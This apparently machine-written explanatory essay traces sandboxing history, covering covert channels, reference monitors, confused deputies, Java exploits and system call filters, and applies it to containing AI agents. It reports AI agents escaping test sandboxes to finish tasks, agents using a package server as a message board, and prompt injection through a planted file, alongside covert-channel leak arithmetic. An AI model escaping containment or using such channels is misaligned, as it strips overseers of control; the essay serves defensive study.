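# What decades of sandbox escapes teach about containing capable software agents

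## What a sandbox is and how programs get out of one

A sandbox is a mechanism that encloses a program and imposes a security policy on it, which is a set of rules about what the program may read, write, run or contact. People use sandboxes when they want to run a program but cannot be sure it is safe. Web browsers sandbox the code that handles web pages, phones sandbox each app, and malware analysts sandbox suspect files to watch them run. More recently, developers have built sandboxes for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by running commands and using tools.

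A program escapes a sandbox when it gains access or causes an effect that the sandbox's policy was meant to prevent. Butler Lampson wrote in the early 1970s about how difficult it is to confine a program, and programs were still escaping in 2026, when AI agents got out of the environments where their developers were testing them.

### Where the definition comes from

For a long time the word "sandbox" had no settled meaning. In *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, Maass and colleagues (2016) tried to define it based on how researchers used it. They reviewed ten years of proceedings from five leading security and operating systems conferences and found 101 papers that might describe a sandbox. Only 49 of these used the word, and only 14 defined it clearly enough to classify.

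The definitions fell into two groups. One described isolation, a bounded place where faulty code cannot harm its surroundings, and the other described enforcement, the checking of code against rules. Both groups included the same technique, which rewrites a program's instructions so that it stays within its own region of memory. Maass and colleagues concluded that the two groups had described two sides of one thing, and defined a sandbox as "an encapsulation mechanism that is used to impose a security policy on software components". They preferred "encapsulation" to "isolation" because fully isolated programs may share nothing, whereas a sandboxed program usually has to cooperate with something outside to be useful. Much of the trouble with sandboxes comes from that cooperation.

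Of the 67 papers that met the survey's criteria, all but four measured how much the sandbox slowed programs down, but the evidence of security was weaker. In 29 papers, the researchers ran one kind of test and otherwise relied on an ad hoc argument, often little more than the claim that the sandbox was secure because its design was. Such arguments are hard to compare and to check for gaps. Speed testing improved over the period, but security testing showed no trend.

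None of the surveyed papers focused on usability, although 17 of the sandboxes required users to write the policy by hand. Maass and colleagues found only four cases in which anyone had adopted one of the sandboxes or clearly used its technique in a product. They suspected that neglect of usability was partly to blame and pointed out that developers' difficulties in applying sandboxes to Chrome, Adobe Reader and Java programs had led to widely exploited holes. The survey covers academic prototypes up to 2014, so its counts are weak evidence about commercial sandboxes. But the weakness it found in the prototypes, a policy that ordinary people could not write correctly, recurs in products.

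### What the two sides have in common

Sandboxes differ most in how much the enclosed program still shares with everything outside.

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and every program on the machine relies on it. It controls memory, storage and processor time, and can reach the user's other files and the network. An attacker who takes over the kernel therefore controls nearly everything on the machine.

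A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) explains that a program needs system calls for anything it does besides computing, which makes them the natural place to enforce a policy.

A process is a running program with its own memory. By default, it shares the kernel, the file system, the network connection and most other resources with other processes, and it has the permissions of the user who started it. A sandbox can restrict this access with a filter that blocks some of the process's system calls.

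A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel. It starts from a package that holds the application and its libraries, and relies on the host's kernel for the rest (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, 2017). Because containers share that kernel, a kernel bug in one is a bug in all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on enclosing AI agents, points out. gVisor, an open-source sandbox, reduces this exposure by handling a container's system calls in its own separate kernel, which makes only a limited set of requests to the host.

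A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor runs it. An attacker who breaks that kernel is still inside the simulated computer. However, the virtual machine and its host still share the hypervisor and the physical hardware. In *The Ideal Versus the Real*, Randal (2019) calls both virtual machines and containers "leaky abstractions" that expose more of the host than they need to. She places the two on a spectrum because engineers can apply the techniques of one to the other.

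A broker is a more privileged process that performs approved actions for a sandboxed one, so the sandboxed process needs less direct access. Chromium's *Sandbox*, the design document of the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, describes an example. The process that draws a web page can open almost nothing by itself, so it sends a request to the broker, which checks the request against the policy and either carries it out or refuses.

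Egress control restricts the network traffic that may leave a sandbox, usually through an allowlist, which names the only destinations permitted. It matters even when the sandbox shares no hardware with the systems outside it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that it has to cover every channel an agent can use, including email and messaging, because an attacker who finds one channel closed will try another.

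### Three routes out, and a plain coding error

Sometimes a sandbox fails because its own code does not enforce its policy. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a case involving links, which can sit in one folder and point to a file in another. If the sandbox checks a file's location before following the link, a program with access to only one folder can reach files outside it. Programmers can fix this error by making the sandbox follow the link first, without changing the policy.

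Three other routes stay open even when the sandbox's code does exactly what its authors wrote.

A *shared resource* is anything that both sides of the boundary use, such as a kernel, a processor, a cache or a package server. The enclosed program can use it to affect the outside or learn about it. An experiment by Kelly and Fuh (2025), in *Sandboxing*, shows how hard it is to stop sharing. They put library code into a process that could make only the read, write and exit system calls. The process could still find out the date and time, because many Linux systems let programs read the clock without a system call, which is faster. If the process crashed, the kernel might also pass a copy of its memory to a crash-reporting program outside. Kelly and Fuh blame conveniences that people added with little concern for security. They still think the sandbox is worth having, since it probably adds more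 work for an attacker than for the defender.

Most sandboxes share far more than that one did. According to the Linux news site LWN, the Linux developer James Bottomley measures the risk by how much shared code a system exposes, and the kernel does badly by that measure.

An *overbroad exception* is a policy rule that permits something for a legitimate reason but allows more than necessary. Some result from carelessness, but even careful people find sandbox policies hard to write. A policy has to block what a program doesn't need and still let it work, and Krzyzanowski notes that working includes easily forgotten tasks such as logging errors. It is harder still to write one policy for many programs. gVisor's developers observe that a system call filter general enough for most workloads ends up allowing most or all of the kernel's interface.

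A *user-granted permission* is access that the policy withholds until a person approves it. The sandbox can work as designed and still let the program through, because the person deciding may be busy or may not understand the request. Pirch and colleagues expect agents to inherit two problems from phones, where people tire of approving requests and grant more access than the task needs.

In practice the routes combine, and an exception often exposes a shared component that contains an error. Linux's io_uring feature speeds up reading and writing by letting a program queue many requests to the kernel at once, so a policy might reasonably allow it. Google (2023) reviewed the attacks on the Linux kernel that outside researchers had submitted to its reward programme. According to Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities*, 60% of the submissions involved io_uring,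 and Google had paid about $1 million for those. In a message to the oss-sec mailing list, Google added that every submission that got past its newer defences had used io_uring.

Google responded by closing the exception. It disabled io_uring in ChromeOS and on its production servers, and blocked Android apps from using it. The bugs were in the kernel, outside any sandbox, but they mattered because sandboxed programs shared that kernel with the rest of the system and policies let those programs reach io_uring. Closing the exception also blocked access to bugs that nobody had found yet, which no patch could have done.

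### An agent that updates a report

A desktop agent works on a user's own computer, with access to some of the user's files and accounts. Desktop agents spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, often without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper that presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, reports that most users of those agents don't use a sandbox, though the evidence is anecdotal.

Suppose a user asks a desktop agent to update a quarterly sales report, and the agent starts in a sandbox with access to nothing. To do the job, it needs the folder that holds the report, a package (ready-made software) to draw the charts, and a web service that stores the new sales figures.

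The user chooses the folder, so access to it is a user-granted permission. A user in a hurry may pick the whole documents folder, which gives the agent access to contracts and tax returns as well as the report. The policy may also contain an overbroad exception that lets the agent change every file in the folder when it needs to change only one. The folder is also a shared resource, because the user will later open its files with ordinary programs outside the sandbox, where anything harmful the agent has left in them can take effect.

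Downloading the package requires a policy exception that lets traffic out to a package server. That server is a shared resource because machines outside the sandbox use it too. If it forwards requests to other addresses or stores what clients send, a program in the sandbox can use it to communicate with many other machines, even if the server is the only entry on the allowlist. The download also brings a stranger's code into the sandbox. Language models sometimes invent package names, and *SideKernel* lists as a known risk that an agent will install malware under such a name.

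The web service is the hardest of the three to make safe. A policy can allow the service's address, but the same address may let a client upload, share or delete files, even though the task requires only reading some figures. Anthropic's engineers came to regard an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent access to every function it can reach there. If the service requires a login, the agent also gets the use of the user's account and all its permissions.

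Stronger isolation does not stop an agent from misusing remote services it is authorised to use. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent and its supervisor into separate virtual machines, which the hardware isolates from each other and from the host. The design is meant to hold even if the agent takes over its own kernel, but its guarantees do not cover the misuse of authorised remote services.

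### How an agent differs from earlier programs

The designer of a conventional sandbox could usually study the program first, because its code was fixed. They could run it, see which files and system calls it used, and write the policy to match. An agent decides what to run as it works. As a result, according to Wang and Zheng's *Sandlock* (2026), developers' machines end up running commands that a model has just written, scripts fetched during the task, and add-ons of unknown origin. Pirch and colleagues point out that even when a task has written instructions, the same instructions can lead to different actions depending on the model and on what else it has read. gVisor's developers describe it as extremely difficult, if not impossible, to define a reliable policy for arbitrary programs that nobody has seen before, and an agent is close to being such a program each time it gets a new task.

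Wang and Zheng respond by dividing the policy. The kernel enforces the rules that can be set in advance, and a small supervisor decides the rest while the agent runs. This makes the policy more flexible, but someone still has to decide what the supervisor should allow.

An agent can also search for a way round an obstacle. Chromium's designers assume, when they reason about speed, that "non-malicious code does not try to access resources it cannot obtain". This is a fair description of a spreadsheet program, which reports an error when it cannot open a file. An agent that cannot download its charting package may look for another copy, server or tool, and may do so only to finish the report. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Its engineers add that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding paths that nobody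 thought to forbid. An agent that escapes to finish a task does not fit well into the old division between benign programs, which stay inside the sandbox, and malicious ones, which try to leave.

Finally, text can redirect an agent. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. An operating system keeps each process's memory separate. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found no similar separation. All four put trusted and untrusted material into the same context, the text the model works from. In the sales example, an old file in the folder could contain an instruction to send the other files to the web service. The agent would break no rule by following it, because the user had given it access to the folder and the service's address was on the allowlist.

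gVisor's developers warn that an attacker who gains control of a program inside a sandbox keeps whatever access the sandbox gives that program. For a web server this may be a single database. For a desktop agent it is the user's folder, the network connection and any account that the user has lent it.

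## 1972 to 1988: the problem of confining a program

In the early 1970s computers cost so much that many people used one machine at once. Their programs shared its memory, and the operating system kept them apart. This worked tolerably well against faulty programs. The US Air Force had a harder problem, because it wanted people with different security clearances to share computers that held secret files, and one of those people might be a spy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that no commercial system was safe enough for this. "Tiger teams", whose job was to break into such systems, had succeeded in every case that the panel knew of. The designers had planned for accidents but dismissed the idea that a customer would attack the machine on purpose.

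### The customer and the service

The Air Force worried about users, but Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, worried about programs that a user runs willingly. In his example, a customer wants to process confidential data with a program that somebody else owns, which he calls the service. A firm might run an outside programmer's payroll program, for instance. Lampson thought that designers already knew how to keep the service away from files that the customer had not given it. But a payroll program has to see the payroll, and it may pass the figures on to its owner. The customer can use wrong results as evidence to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

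Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He wanted a solution that would hold for any program. A confined program might no longer work, or the system might catch it trying to leak, but the leak must not succeed.

He listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak data. The simplest use ordinary storage and messages. The service can keep the data until its owner next runs it, write it to a file in the owner's directory, put it in a temporary file that the owner checks for periodically, or send it as a message to another of the owner's programs.

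The bill is harder to deal with because the owner has a right to see it, and the service can encode data in the amount it charges. A strict format for bills reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no choice), but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take much more far-reaching measures.

Two further examples came from A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Many systems lock a file while a program has it open, so that nobody changes it halfway through. A service that opens and closes a file for reading therefore switches a lock on and off, and its owner can detect the lock by having another program try to open the same file. If the two programs use a few more files to synchronize, they can pass a stream of bits. Forbidding the service to write anything does not help, because it only reads. In Fraser's other example, which needs no file, the service varies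 how much it calculates and how much it uses the disk, and another program observes the effect on the machine's performance.

Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels use anything the kernel maintains that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels use something that wasn't designed to carry information, such as system load. He classed file locks as storage channels, since the kernel keeps a record of which files are open. Other researchers disagreed about the categories, as Crowell, Ng and colleagues recount in *The Confinement Problem* (2013). Richard Kemmerer counted locks as covert, and another researcher argued that storage and timing channels have no clean boundary. However they are classified, locks and system load are both shared resources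 that the service can use without breaking any rule about which files it may read or write.

### Why total isolation is impractical

Lampson's first rule, total isolation, was that a confined program may not call any other program. This is enough to stop leaks, but he dismissed it as "quite impractical". The kernel is a program too, so a confined program could not ask it to open a file, and the file locks show that even this seemingly harmless request can leak information. Even a program that makes no requests depends on the kernel to give it processor time and move its data between memory and disk. Crowell and colleagues point out that a totally isolated program could therefore produce no output and use no processor, storage or network.

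His second rule, transitivity, relaxes the first by letting a confined program call another program that is also confined or that the customer trusts. Nobody can confine the kernel, so the customer has to trust it, and a trustworthy kernel has to block every channel. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system, but for the sake of argument he treated his own list as complete.

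Lampson thought fairly simple techniques would deal with the storage channels once someone had found them all. A kernel could close the file-lock channel, for example, by giving the confined program its own copy of a file whenever somebody else wanted to write to it. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into them. The customer would therefore set the bill, which Lampson compared to a purchase order. The owner publishes the prices, the customer works out the amount, and the service may refuse the job.

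Lampson's fourth rule, enforcement, was that the kernel must impose the customer's decision about system load. The kernel might slow the program down or make pointless disk requests so that the load always looked the way the customer had specified. Lampson found this "conceptually straightforward" but saw that it could waste a lot of machine time. If the customer could tolerate some leakage, limiting how much a covert channel could carry would waste less.

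### How much a slow channel can carry

Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) treated storage and time separately. For storage, he described how to prove that an operating system stops a borrowed program from writing information where a formal policy forbids it. The remaining channels depended on the program and its author being able to perceive time. To close them, he suggested what Crowell and colleagues explain as a virtual clock for each program, which would advance only with that program's own activity, so that nothing another program did could make an operation seem slower. They consider this hard to achieve because almost every system shares resources and its users can look at a real clock.

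Even the storage half of the problem had unexpected channels. Lipner had accepted a rule that gives any new file the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that this rule could create a channel. If less privileged programs can tell that the new files exist, a program can send them a ten-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 files for them to count. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalls proving that an experimental kernel satisfied the leading formal model of secrecy. He then learned from its designer that a program could signal to a less privileged one by using up the disk quota.

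Timing channels proved fast enough to carry readable text in a demonstration that Tom Van Vleck, who worked on the Multics operating system, describes on the history site Multicians. In about 1976 he told a colleague, Bob Mullen, that such channels were too slow and noisy to carry a useful signal. A few days later Mullen showed him two programs running on a large Multics machine at MIT, under its average load. When someone typed a phrase into one, the other typed it out a few seconds later, with an occasional X where a letter had gone wrong. The first program sent the phrase by reading certain pages of a public library file or leaving them alone, and the second timed its own reads to find out which pages were already in memory.

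Both programs did only what the policy allowed. Van Vleck concluded that any resource a system allocates on demand is a channel, which also explains why processor caches later leaked data between programs. He wrote that the system could stop programs from signalling through their demand for the processor only by assigning time slots in advance and leaving the processor idle when a slot went unused. He preferred to inspect programs before letting them run on secret data. That remedy assumes the code exists beforehand, but an AI agent writes much of its code as it works.

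Mullen's point was that noise slows a channel down without closing it, and information theory shows by how much. Suppose that a program can send a one or a zero through some shared resource, and that interference flips each bit with probability *p*. The most that the channel can reliably carry, in bits per use, is

1 − H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

H(*p*) measures the uncertainty that the noise adds. It is 0 if no bits flip, when the channel carries one full bit per use, and 1 if half of them flip, when the channel carries nothing. For a channel that flips 40% of its bits, H(0.4) is about 0.971, which leaves a capacity of about 0.029 bits per use, or one bit for every 34 uses. To get near this limit, a sender needs a code that spreads the message over many uses. But even if the sender just repeats each bit 101 times and the receiver takes the majority, the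 receiver gets about 98% of the bits right.

At ten uses a second, this very poor channel carries about 0.29 bits a second. Sending a terabyte file would take about 870,000 years, a page of text about a day, and a 256-bit encryption key about 15 minutes.

Limiting a channel's capacity therefore protects large files but does little for short secrets. If an engineer made the channel a thousand times slower, the key would still leak in about ten days. To delay the leak for a year, the engineer would have to limit the channel to one bit every 34 hours, and even then, as Lampson warned, nobody could be sure of having found every channel. Short secrets also tend to unlock large files, so someone who has already copied an encrypted terabyte by an ordinary route needs only the key to read it.

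### The reference monitor

The Air Force's panel was concerned with more direct attacks, in which a program reads or changes what it should not. Its remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, this component checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements. The monitor must be tamper-proof, since a program that could alter it could give itself any access. It must check every attempt, and any code it does not check counts as part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standards. Finally, it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise people cannot know that it works.

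Anderson tested Honeywell's GCOS III against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. The operating system could itself be counted as the monitor, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and tiger teams had already broken through it.

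Tiger teams could find flaws by breaking in, but more testing could not make up for the system's size. Anderson wrote that if a team failed to break in, the only conclusion was that the system's security was unknown.

The panel proposed to collect the security functions in a small "security kernel" and prove it correct. The kernel could be the core of a new operating system, or it could run a separate virtual machine for each user. Anderson expected virtual machines to control programs adequately but thought they might allow too little sharing for some uses. The panel also assumed that the hardware worked properly. A reference monitor does not solve Lampson's harder cases, because a program can slow the machine down without making a request that the monitor could refuse.

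### Principles for the three routes

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no one knew how to build a large general-purpose system without flaws. They offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. Two of them, keeping the design small and checking every access, resemble Anderson's requirements. Two more are keeping the design open to inspection, so that only keys and passwords have to stay secret, and requiring two keys instead of one where possible. The other four apply directly to the three routes out of a sandbox.

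The principle of *least common mechanism* is that designers should minimise the mechanisms that more than one user shares and all users depend on, because each is a possible path for information between users. Saltzer and Schroeder advised that, where there is a choice, a new function should go into a library that each user runs separately rather than into the kernel. Users who distrust the function can then avoid any mistakes in it by replacing it or not using it. The principle applies well beyond kernels. In 2026, for example, AI agents used a shared package server as a message board.

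*Least privilege* and *fail-safe defaults* concern overbroad exceptions. Least privilege means that every program gets only the access it needs for its job, which limits the damage from an accident and the number of programs to check when something goes wrong. Fail-safe defaults mean that a program has no access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that if someone forgets to permit a file that a program needs, the program stops and a user complains, but if someone forgets to forbid a file, everything keeps working and the hole may stay open for years. An overbroad exception has the same drawback even in a system that denies by default, because the program works and nobody has a reason to look at the rule again.

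*Psychological acceptability* concerns the permissions that users grant. Users should be able to apply protection correctly as a matter of routine, and the controls should match their own idea of what they want to protect. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a user who has to translate that idea into a very different language "will make errors". This principle can conflict with least privilege, because dividing access more narrowly gives users more decisions to make. Saltzer and Schroeder meant their eight principles as warnings that a design which breaks one deserves a second look, and did not claim that a designer could satisfy all eight at once.

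### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging information. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It stored these in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.

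Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging information. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging information overwrote the billing records.

The licence was too broad an exception, because the compiler needed to write to only one file in the directory but could write to all of them. A narrower licence would have saved the billing records, but it would not have solved the problem. Hardy points out that a customer could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it.

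Hardy considered other obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging information outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send it elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that directory had not existed when the programmers wrote this part of the compiler, and some people were entitled to put output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler each time another was added. The code was correct until somebody else gave the compiler the licence, and foreseeing the problem would have required examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

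According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources. The customer gave it permission to write the customer's files, and Tymshare gave it permission to write in SYSX. It was supposed to use the first for debugging information and the second for statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Anderson's panel had made a similar point in 1972, observing that service functions in most operating systems could not identify their callers and so could not check whether a request was proper.

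Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some programs soon turned out to need more than two, and some kinds of authority did not involve files. The rules for opening a file grew until Hardy needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write them down. Whenever Tymshare changed the rules, it either opened a hole in a previously secure program by adding a permission or broke a working program by adding a restriction.

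The desktop agent that follows an instruction hidden in an old sales file is also a confused deputy, because it uses the user's authority to carry out an instruction from someone who has none.

### Capabilities and the objections to them

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. Most operating systems keep a list of permitted users for each file and check every request against it. In a capability system, a program instead presents a ticket that both identifies the file and authorises its use.

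With capabilities, Tymshare's compiler would have held one for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging information would have supplied another for the output file. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to supply, and knowing the file's name would not have helped. The compiler would not have needed to check anything, because the request would have included the authority to write. Hardy's company built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. He had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but the system was usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special rules.

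Saltzer and Schroeder had already raised three objections to capabilities in 1975. If Doe gives Smith a capability and later regrets it, Doe cannot take it back. Smith can also copy it and give it to others without asking. If Doe wants to know who can now read the file, somebody has to search the whole system for copies. With a list of permitted users, Doe can read the names and cross one out. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommended capabilities for the lowest layer of a system, with something like a list above it, where people decided who got access.

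W. E. Boebert raised another objection to capability systems in 1984. Military policy forbade any program with access to secret files from writing to less secret ones. Boebert described a program at the lower level that stored its capability to write there where a program at the secret level could read it. The secret-level program could then use that capability to leak secrets. Others cited his argument as proof that capability systems could not confine programs at all.

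Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) replied in *Capability Myths Demolished* that Boebert's attack works only where capabilities can travel wherever data can. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so a program can be allowed to read data from a lower level without being able to obtain capabilities there. In these systems, a program can also pass a capability only to a program it already holds a capability for, so a group of programs that starts with no connection to the outside cannot create one by exchanging capabilities within the group. One of the critics acknowledged in 1988 that KeyKOS had confined programs.

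Miller and colleagues answered the objection about taking access back with a method that David Redell had described in 1974. Doe gives Smith a capability for a go-between that passes requests on to the file, and keeps the power to switch the go-between off. Once Doe switches it off, Smith's capability still exists, but neither it nor any copies Smith has handed out can reach the file. This answers the objection as long as Doe sets up the go-between before sharing the file. Miller and colleagues do not address the third complaint, that nobody can easily list who has access. Lists keep a real advantage here for an administrator who has to account for every permission.

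A program that uses capabilities can still be a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues compare capabilities to keys and warn that a program which tries every key it holds until one opens the door is as exposed as Hardy's compiler. To avoid this, the program has to keep track of what each key is for. Capabilities also control only explicit access, so two programs with no capability in common can still signal to each other through the load on a shared processor.

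The most widely used systems kept their access control lists. Miller and colleagues describe the file permissions of Unix and Windows NT as "ambient authority", which a program uses without selecting it. A program on such a system can open any file by name if the user who started the program has the right to open that file, no matter who supplied the name.

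## 1993 to 2025: Java applets and system call filters

Ambient authority was tolerable while people ran programs from sources they knew. In the 1990s, web browsers began downloading small programs and running them immediately, and passing documents from strangers to large viewing programs full of bugs. Nobody was going to replace the operating systems, so people added a checker between the program and the resources it tried to use. Sun Microsystems built one into Java, and researchers at Berkeley put another between the program and the kernel.

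### The Java sandbox

Java applets were small programs in web pages. An applet ran in the same process as trusted Java code, so software, rather than the hardware's separation between processes, had to keep the two apart.

*Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) describes how Robert Wahbe and colleagues showed in 1993 that software could restrict a program's memory access. They rewrote the program's instructions to check each access, which slowed programs by 5 to 30%. Java relied instead on type safety. The system tracks the type of each piece of data and allows only the operations defined for that type. A program therefore cannot treat a number as a memory address, or read data that another class (a unit of Java code) has declared private.

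The main attraction of software protection, apart from working on any operating system, was speed. Wallach and colleagues found that a call between two processes on a PC took 230 microseconds, compared with 0.2 microseconds for a call within one process. Java programs crossed between trusted and untrusted code about 30,000 times per second of processor time. By their rough estimate, using hardware protection for each crossing would have made the programs seven to nine times slower.

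Type safety stopped an applet from accessing memory directly, but the applet could still call Java's library to open a file. Library code that could do harm therefore checked with a component called the security manager before acting. The original policy gave applets no access to files and let them contact only the machine they came from, but it did not restrict code from the user's own disk.

The security manager told the two apart by checking the chain of calls that led to a request. Java keeps a record of this chain and of where each class came from. If any class in the chain had come from the network, the security manager refused the request. An applet could not get around the rule by calling trusted code to open the file, because the applet would still be in the chain.

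However, the library sometimes needs to read a file for a harmless reason. When a program asks for the local time, for example, the library reads a file of time zones, and a strict rule would block this because the program has no right to read files. Early versions handled such cases by counting the calls between the file code and the applet. Later versions let trusted library code mark an operation as privileged, and the search then stopped at that code and did not check the code that had called it.

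Java's designers also made the policy finer-grained. Mullan (2021) explains in *JEP 411*, the proposal to retire the security manager, that Java 1.2 treated all code as untrusted by default and let users grant specific permissions to specific code. Every class in the chain of calls, back to any class that vouched for the operation, had to hold the permission. This followed the principle of least privilege, but it also made the sandbox depend on a growing library. Java 1.0 had eight core packages. By the time the maintainers switched the security manager off, more than 1,000 methods (named blocks of code within classes) had to check for permission, and more than 1,200 had to vouch for their own operations.

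### What the Java exploits had in common

In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public exploits to find out how attackers escaped the sandbox. They discarded those they could not get to work, merged duplicates and reduced the rest to their essential code, which left 61. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three disclosed information and two made the system unavailable. A single research company had published 52 of the original 87, so the proportions below may not match what criminals used.

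Holzinger and colleagues found nine recurring weaknesses. Most exploits used more than one.

| Weakness | Exploits, of 61 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of restricted classes | 32 | Untrusted code used powerful internal parts of the library |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | 31 | Untrusted code loaded classes that should have been out of its reach |
| Unauthorised definition of privileged classes | 31 | The attacker's own class received every permission |
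| Reflective access to methods and fields | 28 | Features that let code inspect other code exposed private parts of the library |
| Confused deputies | 22 | Trusted library code made a call for the attacker |
| Caller sensitivity | 22 | A method behaved differently depending on its immediate caller |
| MethodHandles | 21 | A newer way to call methods indirectly exposed private parts of the library |
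| Serialization and type confusion | 9 | Java rebuilt a stored object in a forbidden state, or mistook one type for another |
| Privileged code execution | 7 | The attacker's code or request ran with the library's full permissions |

For some operations, Java checked only the immediate caller instead of searching the whole call chain. An attacker who called one of these caller-sensitive methods directly failed, but one who found a trusted library class that would pass on the call succeeded. The methods worked as their designers intended, and the attack depended on using the trusted class as a confused deputy.

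Attackers also used deputies in 20 of the 31 exploits that loaded forbidden classes, 13 of the 28 that used reflection, and 12 of those that used MethodHandles. Seven exploits relied on privileged code execution, a more powerful version of the same fault. In four of them, library code in IBM's edition of Java used its own privileges to call whatever method the attacker had supplied.

Those four were the only exploits in which library code explicitly raised its privileges, whereas more than 20 used a privilege that Java granted implicitly to an immediate caller. Holzinger and colleagues take this as a sign that explicit grants are easier to control, though they want more evidence. The pattern fits Hardy's story of the compiler. A programmer who writes a line to raise privileges knows the line is dangerous, but someone who writes an ordinary library class may not know that other code will trust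 it because of where it came from.

The exploits combined these weaknesses into three classes of attack:

- *Restricted-class attacks* (31 exploits, 51%) took several steps to reach an internal class and then used its powers.
- *Single-step attacks* (28 exploits, 46%) needed only one vulnerability.
- *Information-hiding attacks* (2 exploits, 3%) changed private data that the sandbox relied on.

Twenty-two of the restricted-class attacks needed both a confused deputy and a caller-sensitive method, so redesigning a few caller-sensitive methods would have stopped more than a third of the sample. The single-step attacks used unrelated bugs in different components, so no single change would have stopped them all.

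Java protected its restricted classes like capabilities, so any code that got hold of one could use it without a further check. This was safe only if trusted code never handed one out by mistake, and the number of restricted packages to guard rose from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 release of Java 8. Vendors often patched the particular hole that an exploit used without fixing its cause. One exploit for a 2013 vulnerability needed only minor changes to work on a much later version of Java.

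### Why Java dropped the security manager

Java's maintainers deprecated the security manager in 2021 and disabled it in JDK 24, released in March 2025. Its original purpose was to confine applets, but Java's owner, Oracle, had already removed the browser plug-in for them in 2018. The security manager could still limit the damage from faults in ordinary Java programs, but few developers used it for that.

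Mullan blames the design for this. A developer who wanted a program to read files from only one folder could not write a policy that allowed everything except reading other files, and instead had to find and list every other permission the program needed. The rule about callers made this harder, because an application usually had to hold the permissions its libraries needed, even if its own code had no use for them. Library authors could avoid this by vouching for their operations, but doing so safely took more care than most were willing to give. The checks were also slow, so Java left them off by default for programs started from the command line.

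The easiest solution was to grant every permission. Mullan and Buckley report in *JEP 486*, the proposal to disable the security manager, that most of the few applications that turned it on did this. The sandbox was then running but restricting nothing. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about protection that people cannot apply routinely.

Meanwhile the maintainers had to review every change to the methods that checked permissions or authorized operations. They thought their effort was better spent elsewhere, since the security manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. Their claim about low adoption is credible, even though they had an interest in dropping a burdensome feature, because Java had displayed warnings about the removal since 2021 and Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of the warnings.

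Java's maintainers advise developers to use containers, hypervisors or the operating system's own sandboxes instead. These are easier to learn, and they do not depend on Java's library being free of confused deputies. But they normally enclose a whole Java program, whereas the security manager could give one part of a program fewer permissions than another. The maintainers chose not to replace that ability, so a developer who wants to restrict a single add-on now has to move it into a separate process.

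### Filtering system calls

The Berkeley researchers started from a different assumption, that a program can do little harm if its access to the operating system is restricted. Their sandbox, Janus, therefore monitored only a program's system calls and did not restrict what it did in its own memory. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) describes Janus, which they built for the programs that browsers used to display downloaded documents. One of these, Ghostscript, had more than 60,000 lines of code and could run programs contained in a document.

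Janus used a debugging facility in Solaris, Sun's version of Unix. Whenever the document viewer made a system call that mattered to security, the kernel paused the viewer and Janus decided whether to allow the call. Janus refused calls by default. A viewer could use files in one working directory, read a few other files such as shared libraries, and draw in its own window.

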